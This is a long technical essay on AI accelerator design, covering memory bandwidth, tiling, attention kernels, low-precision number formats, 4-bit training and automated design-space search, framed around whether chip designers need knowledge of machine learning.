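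The last column is the total energy divided by the number of multiply-and-adds. By this measure, the matrix instruction is 14 times as efficient as the single multiply-and-add instruction. Dally's slide gives the matrix instruction's overhead as 22%, which seems to be a share of the total energy. The slide's other rows give overhead relative to the arithmetic alone. Calculated that way, the matrix instruction's overhead is 27%, which matches a course slide from Stanford (2024). The energy figures are for an old manufacturing process, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute values.

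To add such an instruction, a designer only has to know that the programs contain many matrix products. The principle isn't specific to AI. Dally has worked on accelerators since 1985, including machines for simulating circuits, solving logic problems and assembling genomes. These machines amortise overhead in the same way, each for a different operation. The genome processor, Darwin, was up to 15,000 times faster at its task.

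### What the loops determine

A matrix product is three nested loops:

```
for b in 1..B:          input rows
  for f in 1..F:        neurons
    for d in 1..D:      numbers per input row
      out[b,f] += in[b,d] × w[d,f]
```

The loops show how often the chip can reuse each number. The value in[b,d] doesn't depend on f, so the chip can use each input number for F neurons. Similarly, w[d,f] doesn't depend on b, so the chip can use each weight for B inputs. The chip benefits from this reuse only if it keeps the number nearby until the next use, which depends on the order of the loops and the size of the on-chip memory.

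Suppose all three bounds are 4, so there are 64 multiply-and-adds. A chip that keeps nothing reads two numbers for each, or 128 in total. A chip that works on one 2 × 2 tile of the output at a time reads two input rows and two columns of weights per tile, which is 16 numbers per tile and 64 for all four tiles. A chip with room for the whole 4 × 4 output reads only 32.

In general, a T × T tile allows T operations per number read, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, or T/2 per byte with 16-bit numbers. This is enough to estimate buffer size. Dally gives the speed of NVIDIA's H100 GPU as about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and its memory bandwidth as 3.4 trillion bytes per second, so its ridge point is 294 operations per byte. T therefore has to be at least 588, and the tile takes up 1.4 megabytes at four bytes per running sum.

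Halving the memory traffic again would take a tile four times as large. Matrix products still gain more from extra memory than Fourier transforms do. Kung notes that the greatest possible speedup for Fourier transforms grows only with the logarithm of the device's memory.

Using several layers of memory can save energy, because reading a 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the multipliers, 50 from a larger one elsewhere on the chip and 640 from off-chip memory. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, Dally (2022) summarises accelerator design as starting with a matrix multiplier and then arranging the loops to reuse data as much as possible, without fixing the number or size of the memory layers. When NVIDIA's researchers searched for such arrangements for ResNet-50, an image classifier, they improved its energy efficiency by 43%.

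Sometimes the tile size comes from outside the workload. Liu, Zapater and Atienza (2026), in *Mitigating the Bandwidth Wall via Data-Streaming System-Accelerator Co-Design*, chose 4-kilobyte tiles to match the size of a memory page, the unit in which an operating system manages memory. Their accelerator can then fetch a tile with one transfer and at most one address lookup. Its 20-kilobyte buffer holds one output tile and two tiles for each of the two inputs, so that it can load one input tile while using the other. In simulations of BERT and an image transformer, the design was up to 22 times faster than a CPU alone.

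FuriosaAI, a Korean chip company, went further and built a commercial chip around the loops. Kim, Choi and colleagues write a matrix product in *TCP* as mk,kn→mn. The letter k appears in both inputs but not in the output, so the chip sums over it. The same notation covers arrays with more dimensions, which other chips have to cut into matrices of a fixed size. The compiler reads the expression, tries different loop orders and ways of dividing the arrays, and estimates the time and energy of each. The multipliers can work as one large unit or as many small ones, for instance one per attention head.

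The company reports that its chip delivers 2.7 times the H100's performance per watt on LLaMA 2-7B. The company ran this test itself, and the two chips differ in many other ways. Still, neither the notation nor the compiler's search uses information about what the arrays are for.

### Why generating text depends on bandwidth

When a model generates text, matrix multiplications with 16-bit weights have an arithmetic intensity of about B for a batch of B texts, as in the earlier roofline examples. The intensity of attention stays near 1 at any batch size because each text has its own KV cache. If several query heads share a set of keys and values, its intensity rises to the number of heads sharing that set.

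LLaMA 2-13B on a single H100 shows how far this is from a ridge point of 294. The weights take up 26 gigabytes, and the cache for a text of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7. If the chip runs at its peak rates and moves each number only once, the times are:

| Task | Data moved | Time for memory | Operations | Time for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a prompt of 8,192 tokens | 33 GB | 10 ms | over 213 trillion | over 213 ms |
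| Write the next token | 33 GB | 10 ms | 33 billion | 0.03 ms |

Attention would add to the prompt's 213 trillion operations. Both tasks move about the same amount of data, but processing the prompt takes thousands of times as much arithmetic. A single user can get at most about 100 tokens per second, and adding multipliers wouldn't raise that limit.

Ten such texts fit into the H100's 94 gigabytes. To add one token to each text, the chip has to read 93 gigabytes, which takes 27 milliseconds, so it writes about 365 tokens per second in total. The intensity is 3.5 operations per byte, so the chip still uses only about 1% of its peak arithmetic rate. Unlimited memory capacity wouldn't solve the problem either, because each extra text adds 6.7 billion bytes of cache to read along with its 33 billion operations. The intensity can therefore never exceed about 5.

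The threshold is higher on newer chips. Keynote slides from NVIDIA (2025) list Blackwell Ultra at 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, lists its bandwidth as 8 trillion bytes per second, so its ridge point is 1,875 operations per byte. A 4-bit weight takes half a byte, so each input row adds four operations per byte of weights, and the chip needs about 470 rows at once to keep its multipliers busy.

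### Attention without the table of scores

Computing attention in the obvious order causes most of its memory traffic during prompt processing. For one head of LLaMA 2-13B and 8,192 tokens, the table of scores has 67 million entries and occupies 134 megabytes. A chip that writes the scores to memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the resulting proportions and reads those back for the second matrix product moves 537 megabytes. The queries, keys, values and outputs together occupy only 8.4 megabytes.

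The two matrix products take 34 billion operations. With the table, that is 63 operations per byte, well below the H100's ridge point. Without it, the figure could be as high as 4,100, though a real chip would get less because it has to read some of the keys and values more than once. A designer with a roofline chart could see that removing the table would be worthwhile.

The softmax seems to stand in the way, because it divides by a sum over all the scores, and the chip doesn't know that sum until it has seen the last one. FlashAttention's running totals get around this. The kernel can rescale them without error when a later chunk contains a higher score, thanks to an identity from school algebra:

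exp(score − new maximum) = exp(score − old maximum) × exp(old maximum − new maximum)

Suppose the first chunk has scores 2 and 1, with values 10 and 20, and the second has a single score of 3, with a value of 40.

- After the first chunk, the maximum is 2. The sum of the exponentials is 1 + 0.368 = 1.368, and the weighted total of the values is 10 + 20 × 0.368 = 17.36.
- The second chunk raises the maximum to 3. The kernel multiplies both running quantities by exp(2 − 3) = 0.368, which gives 0.503 and 6.39.
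- It then adds the new score's contribution, 1 to the sum and 40 to the total, and divides 46.39 by 1.503. The answer is 30.9, the same as from a softmax over all three scores at once.

A designer can derive this without knowing what attention is for, but only from the formula. If the workload description were a recording of memory accesses, it would include the writes and reads of the table. A designer who took those as given might add expensive, unnecessary bandwidth to handle them.

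Designers who know the arithmetic don't always build chips to suit it. Wu, Xiao and colleagues note in *Combating the Memory Walls* that most accelerators with systolic arrays have no built-in support for FlashAttention. NVIDIA, however, now designs specifically for attention, and its keynote slides list new attention instructions, with a twofold gain, among the changes in Blackwell Ultra.

FlashAttention helps much less when a model is generating text. The model processes one query at a time, so the table of attention scores for each head is a single row of 16 kilobytes. The chip has to read that head's keys and values, which take up 4.2 megabytes, with or without FlashAttention.

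### Grids for long texts

Yüzügüler and colleagues searched for the grid shape that best balances memory accesses against idle cells for different networks. For CNNs, the most efficient shape was 66 rows by 32 columns. For transformers it was 20 by 128, which was about 1.7 times as efficient as any of the square grids they compared it with. The search needed only the sizes of the arrays and a model of the hardware.

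But the sizes were those of 2022, and the transformers were versions of BERT with texts of at most 500 tokens. Google has since done the opposite and given Ironwood larger grids than the 128 × 128 ones in TPU v3, probably because training and long prompts provide thousands of input rows for each block of weights.

Wu and colleagues designed their accelerator, PLENA, for AI agents that browse the web or edit code. Such agents can use up to 100 times as many tokens per task as chatbots. For LLaMA-3-70B, the KV cache for one 128,000-token text takes about 39 gigabytes. Only a few such caches fit in memory at once, so each block of weights is multiplied by only a few input rows.

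If each cell of a 64 × 64 grid accumulates one result, eight input rows use only an eighth of the cells. PLENA arranges the same 4,096 multipliers as an 8 × 512 array made of 64 smaller 8 × 8 grids. In LLaMA-3-70B, a typical sum has 8,192 terms, so each small grid computes part of it and a tree of adders combines the parts. For attention, where the sums have only 128 terms, the array splits into groups that work on separate heads.

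In simulation, PLENA produced up to 2.23 times as many tokens per second as an NVIDIA A100 and up to 4.70 times as many as Google's TPU v6e, with the same number of multipliers and the same memory. These results are for the whole system, which also stores the weights and the cache in low precision. The grid's shape therefore accounts for only part of the speedup, since rearranging the multipliers can't help when memory access limits the chip's speed.

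### Separate machines for reading and writing

Reading a prompt needs arithmetic and writing the response needs bandwidth, so a chip balanced for one task is wasteful for the other. Disaggregated serving avoids this waste by using separate machines for the two tasks, but the machines that read the prompt have to send the KV cache to the machines that write the response. This transfer adds little time. At the 900 gigabytes per second that Dally gives for the H100's links, sending a 6.7-gigabyte cache takes at least 7 milliseconds, while reading the prompt took over 213 milliseconds.

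Slides from NVIDIA (2025) describe Dynamo, software that works this way, using one group of GPUs for prompts and another for generation. NVIDIA claims 2.5 times the throughput for a 70-billion-weight Llama model on H100-generation GPUs, and projects 30 times the throughput for DeepSeek-R1 on a rack of 72 newer GPUs.

In Dynamo, the two groups can consist of identical GPUs, but companies have also started to build different chips. Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit* reports that NVIDIA vice president Ian Buck has argued for specialised processors for inference on long texts, which can run to millions of tokens. According to a note on NVIDIA's *Blackwell Ultra* page, the company added the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator for low-latency inference, to its Vera Rubin platform in March 2026.

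A designer could work out from the table of times that two kinds of machine would be better than one. To decide how many of each to build, the designer also has to know how long prompts are compared with answers. That ratio depends on what people use the models for, and it changed when agents began to read whole web pages and code repositories.

### What the description leaves out

Dally says NVIDIA's GPUs became about 1,000 times faster at inference in the ten years to 2023. He attributes a factor of about 16 to smaller number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to sparsity.

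The instructions and the manufacturing together account for a factor of 31, and a designer could have made both improvements without knowing anything about neural networks. The number formats and sparsity account for a further factor of 32. These change the results of the computation, so someone had to know that the change was acceptable. The figures are for peak speed and the attribution is rough, but by this estimate a designer who made only changes that preserve the results would have ended the decade with chips about a thirtieth as fast as the actual ones.

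A designer can't tell from a list of operations which numbers a chip can safely round. The two matrices in a matrix product play the same role in the arithmetic, but Wu and colleagues keep activations in a more precise format than weights and cached keys and values because activations are more sensitive to rounding.

The same applies to sparsity. The A100 and H100 can run twice as fast if two out of every four weights are zero, but someone has to remove the weights and check that the model still works. Kim and colleagues decided against circuits for fine-grained sparsity partly because the circuits would take up chip area and power, which any engineer could calculate. They also found that low precision had worked better than removing weights for large language models, which only experiments with such models could establish.

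The description also treats the model as fixed, but the model may be easier to change than the chip. The 600 × 600 matrix that took the first TPU 18 microseconds would have taken 8 if the model's developers had shrunk it to 512 × 512. At 768 × 768, it would have taken the same 18 microseconds and held 64% more weights.

Sharing keys and values makes an even bigger difference. If LLaMA 2-13B had 8 key-value heads instead of 40, as in the earlier example, 50 texts would fit on the H100 instead of ten. The chip would still read 93 gigabytes per step, but it would generate about 1,825 tokens per second instead of 365. A designer who knew only the arithmetic could calculate this and ask for a smaller matrix or fewer heads, but someone else would have to train the altered model to find out whether it still performed well.

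## Does choosing low precision require knowing that neural networks tolerate error?

A designer who splits a matrix product into tiles can check the new chip by comparing its outputs with the old chip's. An 8-bit chip that replaces a 16-bit one fails this check because its outputs differ, and the designer can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether the difference matters.

### What narrower numbers save

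Low-precision arithmetic saves energy and chip area because it needs smaller circuits. A binary multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. A floating-point number has a few significant digits and an exponent that places the point, and handling the exponent takes additional circuits. Jouppi and colleagues cited in 2017 that 8-bit integer multiplication can use as little as a sixth of the energy and area of 16-bit floating-point multiplication, and both effects contribute to this saving.

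Designers now choose mainly among 8-bit and 4-bit formats, where the type of number still makes a difference. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) estimates that integers use 37% less energy than floating-point numbers at 8 bits and 38% less at 4 bits. A matrix unit that handles both widths is about 34% smaller with integers. The two main 4-bit floating-point formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, differ little in chip area. *M2XFP* (2026) puts the processing tile for NVFP4 at 2,105 square micrometres, 2.3% larger than the tile for MXFP4.

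The speed gains are larger. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the company's Blackwell GPUs multiply matrices twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. With 4-bit numbers, they are four times as fast on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300. Narrow numbers also use less memory, which matters more when a model is generating text.

### Rounding four numbers by hand

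Suppose a chip has to store the numbers 0.9, −0.3, 0.05 and 2.1 as 4-bit integers from −7 to 7. It divides them all by a shared scale, rounds, and multiplies by the scale again when it needs the values. The largest number should become 7, so the scale is 2.1 / 7 = 0.3. The table shows the result, and what happens if the last number is 21 instead:

| Case | Scale | Stored integers | Recovered numbers | Sum |
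|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last number is 2.1 | 0.3 | 3, −1, 0, 7 | 0.9, −0.3, 0, 2.1 | 2.70 (exact: 2.75) |
| Last number is 21 | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 21 | 21.00 (exact: 21.65) |
| Last number is 21, a scale for each pair | 0.129 and 3 | 7, −2, 0, 7 | 0.9, −0.26, 0, 21 | 21.64 (exact: 21.65) |

In the second row, one outlier has wiped out the other three numbers. The third row uses block scaling, which here gives each pair its own scale, so the outlier spoils only its neighbour. Microscaling formats apply block scaling to small blocks in hardware. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, standardised a family of these formats in 2023.

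In MXFP4, a block of 32 numbers shares one 8-bit scale. Each number is stored as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. These values are closer together near zero, where an integer format would be coarse. The scale must be a power of two, which wastes some of the range. A block whose largest number is 2.1 would ideally have a scale of 2.1 / 6 = 0.35, but MXFP4 rounds this up to 0.5, so no number in the block reaches 6.

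NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 numbers and allows fractional scales, with a further scale for the whole array. It takes 4.5 bits per number, including the block scales, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4. Storing the weights of LLaMA 2-13B in NVFP4 would shrink them from 26 gigabytes to about 7.3.

Another remedy is to mix the numbers before rounding them. A Hadamard transform does this by replacing them with scaled sums and differences of all of them. It turns (0.9, −0.3, 0.05, 21) into about (10.8, −9.9, −10.2, 11.1), which has no outlier. The transform is a kind of rotation, so if the chip applies it to both inputs of a matrix product, the two rotations cancel and the product is unchanged apart from rounding. With only four numbers, the total squared error after rounding and rotating back falls only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.74, but longer blocks spread an outlier more thinly.

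Nothing in these techniques is specific to neural networks. A specialist in audio compression would recognise most of them.

### Running finished models at 8 bits

Prabhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Voyager*, describe a program that generates accelerator circuits and can run entire test datasets through an exact software model of each circuit. They tried several formats on six trained networks. Four of the networks show how much the effect varies (accuracy in per cent):

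| Network | 32-bit floating point | 8-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 8-bit integer, microscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 71.5 | 69.2 | 71.5 | 70.7 |
| MobileNetV2 (images) | 71.1 | 62.5 | 66.0 | 71.3 |
| ViT (images) | 84.1 | 83.8 | 75.4 | 84.0 |
| BERT (sentiment of a text) | 93.2 | 93.1 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

Microscaled integers stayed within one percentage point of 32-bit accuracy on all six networks. With plain integers, ResNet-18 lost no accuracy, but ViT, a transformer for images, lost almost nine points. A designer who had tested only ResNet-18 would have built the plain integer chip without seeing the loss on ViT. With 8-bit floating point the pattern reversed, and MobileNetV2 lost almost nine points. "Neural networks tolerate 8 bits" is therefore too crude a rule for choosing a format.

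The microscaled design was also the smallest with a 32 × 32 grid, at 1.44 square millimetres compared with 1.63 for 8-bit floating point, but it was the largest with an 8 × 8 grid. The accuracy tests are limited by today's standards, since the largest language model tested has 110 million weights.

At 4 bits, the best format depends on which other techniques the engineers use. *INT v.s. FP* finds that microscaled integers are more accurate than floating point at 8 bits and less accurate at 4, but that 4-bit integers can be more accurate than NVFP4 when a random Hadamard rotation is added. A low-precision format can also be less efficient than it first appears. In the *M2XFP* comparison, rival 4-bit designs had to keep some arrays at 8 bits to reach the same accuracy, and one needed 8 bits for more than half of its arrays, which removed much of its speed advantage.

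### Training in 4 bits

Rounding causes more trouble in training than in inference, because each training step starts from weights that earlier rounding has already affected. Several groups have nevertheless trained language models mostly in 4 bits. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports a 12-billion-weight model trained on 10 trillion tokens, which NVIDIA believed was the longest documented 4-bit run at the time. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares recipes on two mid-sized models. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shorter experiment at the chipmaker AMD. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest run, which trained a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion weights.

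The table gives the increase in loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. BF16 is the usual 16-bit format for training.

| Source | Weights (used per token) | Tokens | Compared with | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 8-bit training | under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% late in training |
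| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 billion | about 2 billion | BF16 | 0.2% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | stretches of BF16 | under 0.4% on average |

The last figure is less direct than the others. NVIDIA took copies of the 550-billion-weight model at three points in the run, switched them to BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the loss over those stretches, rather than training a second model entirely in BF16.

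A small increase in loss doesn't necessarily make a model less capable. The 12-billion-weight model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while its 8-bit counterpart scored 62.62%. The first model did slightly better in mathematics but worse on coding tests, where it averaged 56.7% compared with 59.5%.

None of these models is 4-bit throughout, and the 12-billion-weight model needed four adjustments:

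- **Some layers stay in 16 bits.** These make up about 15% of the network, mostly at the end. Training diverged when every linear layer was in 4 bits, because the last few need more range and precision.
- **Random Hadamard transforms** spread out the outliers in the matrix product that computes the gradients of the weights (the nudges that training applies to them).
- **Weights share scales in square blocks** of 16 × 16. The backward pass reads each weight matrix by columns instead of rows. With ordinary blocks it would round the weights differently from the forward pass, and so compute nudges for a slightly different network.
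- **Gradients are rounded at random.** If the nearest available values are 0 and 0.5, ordinary rounding turns a gradient of 0.1 into 0 every time. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 a fifth of the time. Over 1,000 steps the nudges add up to about 100, as they should, instead of 0.

The loss got worse when NVIDIA's researchers removed any one of these adjustments, but not all of them are indispensable. Agrusa and colleagues got better results after dropping the square blocks and replacing stochastic rounding with another unbiased method. They still needed the 16-bit layers, because with all layers in 4 bits, even their best recipe diverged on the 8-billion-weight model after 300 billion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* keeps still more in higher precision, including the embeddings and the projections around attention.

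Wang and colleagues at AMD also dealt with rounded weights that jump back and forth between values. If the available values are 0 and 0.5, a weight that moves from 0.249 to 0.251 makes its rounded copy jump by 0.5, and the copy can jump back at the next step. The team measured how far each weight and its rounded copy travelled over 200 steps. If the copy had moved more than four times as far as the weight, they set the weight to its rounded value. This cut the extra steps needed to reach the target loss from 20% to 5%.

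All this affects the chip as well as the training recipe. A chip with only 4-bit multipliers could not run any of these recipes, because they also need 16-bit matrix products and 32-bit sums. 4-bit numbers are useful even on a chip that can't multiply them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, did the main arithmetic in 8 bits on GPUs without 4-bit units, but stored activations and sent them between chips in 4 bits. They report that this saved memory and bandwidth without harming training.

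### Removing weights and compressing the cache

Sparsity raises the same question as precision, because NVIDIA's sparse mode skips two of every four weights, and those weights affected the network's output before they were removed.

If the weights are 0.9, −0.3, 0.05 and 2.1, the obvious ones to delete are the middle two. With inputs of 1, the sum becomes 3.0 instead of 2.75, an error of 9%, compared with 2% for rounding to 4 bits. The sparse version takes 36 bits to store two 16-bit weights and their positions, while the rounded version takes 16 bits plus a share of the scale. Kim and colleagues also prefer low precision, though an example with four weights proves nothing about language models.

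*AI+HW 2035*, a research roadmap by Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), lists both low precision and sparsity under "hardware-aware training", in its algorithm layer rather than its hardware layer. This classification makes sense because the circuit is the easier part of both techniques to design.

The KV cache is another target for compression. TurboQuant, an algorithm that researchers introduced in *TurboQuant* (2025), compresses it without any tuning on data. *PolyKV* (2026) explains the steps:

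1. Apply a random rotation to each key or value. Whatever the original numbers were, the rotated ones now follow nearly the same bell curve.
2. Replace each rotated number with the nearest entry in a fixed list. For 3 bits the list has eight entries, which are ±0.245, ±0.756, ±1.344 and ±2.152 standard deviations.
3. To read the cache, look up the entries and reverse the rotation.

The bell curve is known in advance, so one list works for every model and text. With b bits, the squared error is at most 2.7 / 4ᵇ times the vector's squared length, so each extra bit cuts the bound to a quarter. No method could do better than 1 / 4ᵇ.

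The theory behind TurboQuant is much older than language models. It goes back to Claude Shannon's work on the minimum error possible with a given number of bits, and *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) cites papers from 1960 and 1982 on how to choose the list of values that numbers are rounded to. Someone who knew this theory but nothing about attention could have invented the algorithm.

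At 3 bits, the 6.7-gigabyte cache from the earlier LLaMA 2-13B example would shrink to about 1.3 gigabytes. *PolyKV* puts the squared error at about 0.03, so a typical key is recovered with an error of about 17% of its length. No one can tell from Shannon's theory whether a language model still answers properly with keys this inaccurate, so someone has to run the model to find out.

### Can an accuracy test replace the knowledge?

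The main objection to the idea that a designer has to know about error tolerance is that running the model doesn't require understanding it. A program could start with every layer at 16 bits, narrow one layer, run a test, keep the change if the score stays acceptable, and go on to the next, using nothing but the score. Tools for scientific software already work this way, lowering the precision of one variable after another as long as the final result stays within a stated tolerance.

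Engineers use similar methods on language models. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes how its developers fit a very large mixture-of-experts model onto a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. A script ran each layer with the original weights and again with the compressed ones, and measured how much the layer's output changed. The script helped them choose 2, 3 or 4 bits for different parts of the network. With 40 layers and three possible widths, there are about 10¹⁹ combinations, but judging each layer separately takes only 120 measurements. *Voyager* goes further towards automating the choice for hardware, since it reports accuracy and chip area for each format.

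So I think the objection largely holds for running a finished model. The designer needs a test and a passing score, but doesn't need to know how the model works internally.

Whoever writes the test still needs this knowledge, however. NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight model passes if the test is MMLU-Pro but might fail if it is coding, where the model lost almost three points. The researchers suspected that the coding result was partly noise, because one of the scores had dropped at the last evaluation. Judging whether they were right requires knowing how such scores usually behave. For *DeepInfer-Mac*, too, someone had to judge that a change in a layer's output was a reasonable stand-in for damage to the model's answers.

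Training is a more serious difficulty, because recipes can't be ranked reliably until late in a run. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. At six operations per weight per token, training a model with 3 billion active weights on 150 billion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²¹ operations, or 750 hours on an H100 at peak speed. A company can easily afford one such test, but a blind search through 1,000 recipes would take 750,000 hours. The AMD experiment stopped at about 2 billion tokens, so the small differences between its better recipes may not persist with more training.

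A designer might hope to avoid the wait by measuring numerical error directly, which needs no machine learning at all. Wang and colleagues compared the two, and the error turned out to be an unreliable guide:

- Stochastic rounding made one of the gradients noisier, but they kept it because it removes the bias.
- A scheme with extra, more precise scales reduced the error more than any other technique, yet it lowered the loss by only 0.004.
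- Adding a small correction to each layer reduced the error slightly and raised the loss by 0.007.
- A supposedly better estimate of the gradients also reduced the error slightly, and raised the loss by 0.2, which is a disaster by the standards of these experiments.
- The fix for jumping weights lowered the loss most, by 0.008, although it doesn't make any single multiplication more accurate.

The error figures came from artificial data, so measurements on real activations might have been a better guide. Still, an engineer who trusted the figures would have picked the wrong techniques.

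Some methods need more than a score, because they change the model to suit the format. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how its developers trained the model further with 4-bit rounding switched on, so that it could adapt to the lost precision. They kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights and rounded it to 4 bits for each forward pass. They calculated the weight updates from the rounded network, then applied them to the master copy as if no rounding had taken place. They had to ignore the rounding at this step because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the true gradient is almost always zero. The method requires the weights, suitable training data and a working knowledge of how training goes wrong. A chip designer without these would have to ask someone else to retrain the model for each candidate format.

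But much of what makes 4-bit training work comes from statistics and signal processing. A good numerical analyst who saw training only as a long calculation that kept going wrong might well think of unbiased rounding, or of using rotations to reduce outliers. The need for 16-bit layers near the end of the network is harder to foresee, but a patient experimenter could discover it by trial and error.

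Chip designers also have to commit to a format early. NVIDIA released Blackwell, which has 4-bit units, in 2024, and published its 10-trillion-token training run in September 2025. Engineers can do some testing before a chip exists by rounding numbers to the new format and multiplying them in 16 bits on existing hardware, as the AMD team did. But Blackwell's designers can't have had public evidence that long 4-bit training runs would work. Their choice didn't depend on training alone, since 4-bit units are also useful for inference.

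### When the answer has to have 64 bits

Scientific computing usually needs 64-bit numbers, because small errors can build up over a long simulation, which can't be retrained to compensate as a neural network can. Low-precision chips are still useful for this work because of a method that Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues published in 2012.

The Ozaki scheme multiplies matrices much as you would multiply 23 by 47 if you could only multiply single digits. You would compute 2×4, 2×7, 3×4 and 3×7, shift each product to its proper place, and add 800 + 140 + 120 + 21 to get 1,081. The answer is exact even though each multiplication used only single digits. Similarly, the scheme splits each matrix of 64-bit numbers into several matrices of shorter numbers, multiplies these on low-precision units that keep every digit of the result, and adds the products.

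*DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) applies the scheme to 8-bit floating-point units, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends it to 4-bit units. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) is about ensuring that the result is as accurate as with native 64-bit arithmetic.

With this scheme, using low-precision multipliers doesn't change the results, so a designer could justify them without knowing that neural networks exist. But the benefit would be small. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so with 7 digits per slice there are eight slices and up to 64 products, or 36 if the software skips the pairs too small to matter. By the square rule, a 53-digit multiplier is about 57 times the size of a 7-digit one. A chip built purely for science would therefore do about as well with either kind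 of multiplier. Emulation is attractive mainly because AI companies have already paid for chips full of small multipliers, since each small product is precise enough on its own for a neural network.

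## Can a search that knows nothing about machine learning find a good AI chip?

A program that tries out designs and keeps the ones with the best scores needs no built-in knowledge of multipliers or neural networks. Engineers have used such programs on AI accelerators for years, and some of the resulting designs beat hand-made ones in simulation. These results don't prove that a designer can do without knowledge of machine learning, because people prepare every search using some of their own knowledge.

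### How a search works

A design-space search begins with a template, a general plan for a chip that leaves some quantities, called parameters, open. Each combination of parameter values is one candidate design. Constraints rule out some candidates, such as those that exceed a limit on chip area. An evaluator, usually a simulator, estimates how a candidate would run the workload and reduces the result to a score, such as the time taken. The search program proposes a candidate, receives its score and proposes another.

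Suppose a hypothetical chip has room for nine blocks. Each block is either a set of multipliers that does 20 trillion operations per second or a memory channel that delivers 0.2 trillion bytes per second. Program A performs 100 billion operations on 2 billion bytes, and program B performs ten times as many operations on the same amount of data. With the roofline model as the evaluator, some of the scores are:

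| Multiplier blocks | Memory channels | Time for A (ms) | Time for B (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 3 | 6 | **1.7** | 16.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | **7.1** |
| 8 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

A search that uses only the scores will end up with three multiplier blocks for A and seven for B. The search program is the same in both cases, and the chips differ because somebody put a different workload into the evaluator.

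This example has eight possible designs, so a program can try them all. Real design spaces are far too large for that, and search methods differ mainly in how they pick the next candidate. Random search picks without using earlier scores. Hill climbing makes a small change to the best design so far and keeps the change if the score improves. Evolutionary search does something similar with a population of designs. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the most promising candidate.

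### PRIME

*Data-Driven Offline Optimization for Architecting Hardware Accelerators* (Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration of how little information a search program needs. Its chip template is a grid of processing elements that multiply matrices. Ten parameters set the grid's width and height, the numbers of cores and compute lanes, the sizes of five memories, and the bandwidth to off-chip memory. Simulating all 452,760,000 combinations would take over 14 years at one second each. Many combinations also fail, for example because the compiler can't fit the program onto the chip, and usually the only way to find out which ones is to simulate them.

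The PRIME method uses no simulator while it optimises. Its developers first simulated a random sample of designs and kept the slowest working ones, up to 8,000, along with designs that had failed. They then trained a neural network, called a surrogate, to predict a chip's latency from its ten parameter values.

The difficulty with surrogates is that a search is very good at finding their mistakes. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that some odd design will be extremely fast, the search will go straight to it. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the surrogate to be pessimistic, by minimising roughly this quantity:

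(prediction error)² − α × (predicted latency of suspiciously good designs) − β × (predicted latency of failed designs)

The weights α and β are positive, so training pushes up the predicted latency of designs for which it is implausibly low and of designs known to fail. An evolutionary-style search then looked for the best design according to the surrogate. The simulator was not used again until the end, when it scored the final 256 candidates.

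Over nine networks, the resulting chips were on average 2.46 times as fast as the best design in the data. Since the data contained only slow designs, the comparison with other search methods is more informative. Kumar and colleagues ran those methods with the same number of simulated working designs, but let each method's search determine which designs were simulated. PRIME's chips were still 1.54 times as fast as those from evolutionary search, the best of the other methods. Almost all of this advantage came from the two halves of a speech recogniser, where PRIME's chips were about six times as fast. On the other seven networks, the average advantage was only 4%.

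PRIME also designed chips that were, on average, 2.69 times as fast as the EdgeTPU and took up about a third less area. Google's engineers had designed the EdgeTPU, a small accelerator, mainly for image classification, but PRIME's chips were 1.85 times as fast even on the three image classifiers in the comparison. These times are simulated, though, and each of PRIME's chips has to run only one network, while the EdgeTPU has to run them all.

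Kumar and colleagues also designed chips for networks that were missing from the data. For this they gave the surrogate a few numbers about each application: how many operations of three types it contains, the size of its weights, the size of its instructions, and the total number of arithmetic operations. Two of the networks show how much such numbers reveal:

| Network | Weights | Arithmetic operations | Operations per byte of weights |
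|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net (divides images into regions) | 3.69 MB | 13.7 billion | about 3,700 |
| Speech decoder | 19 MB | 40 million | about 2 |

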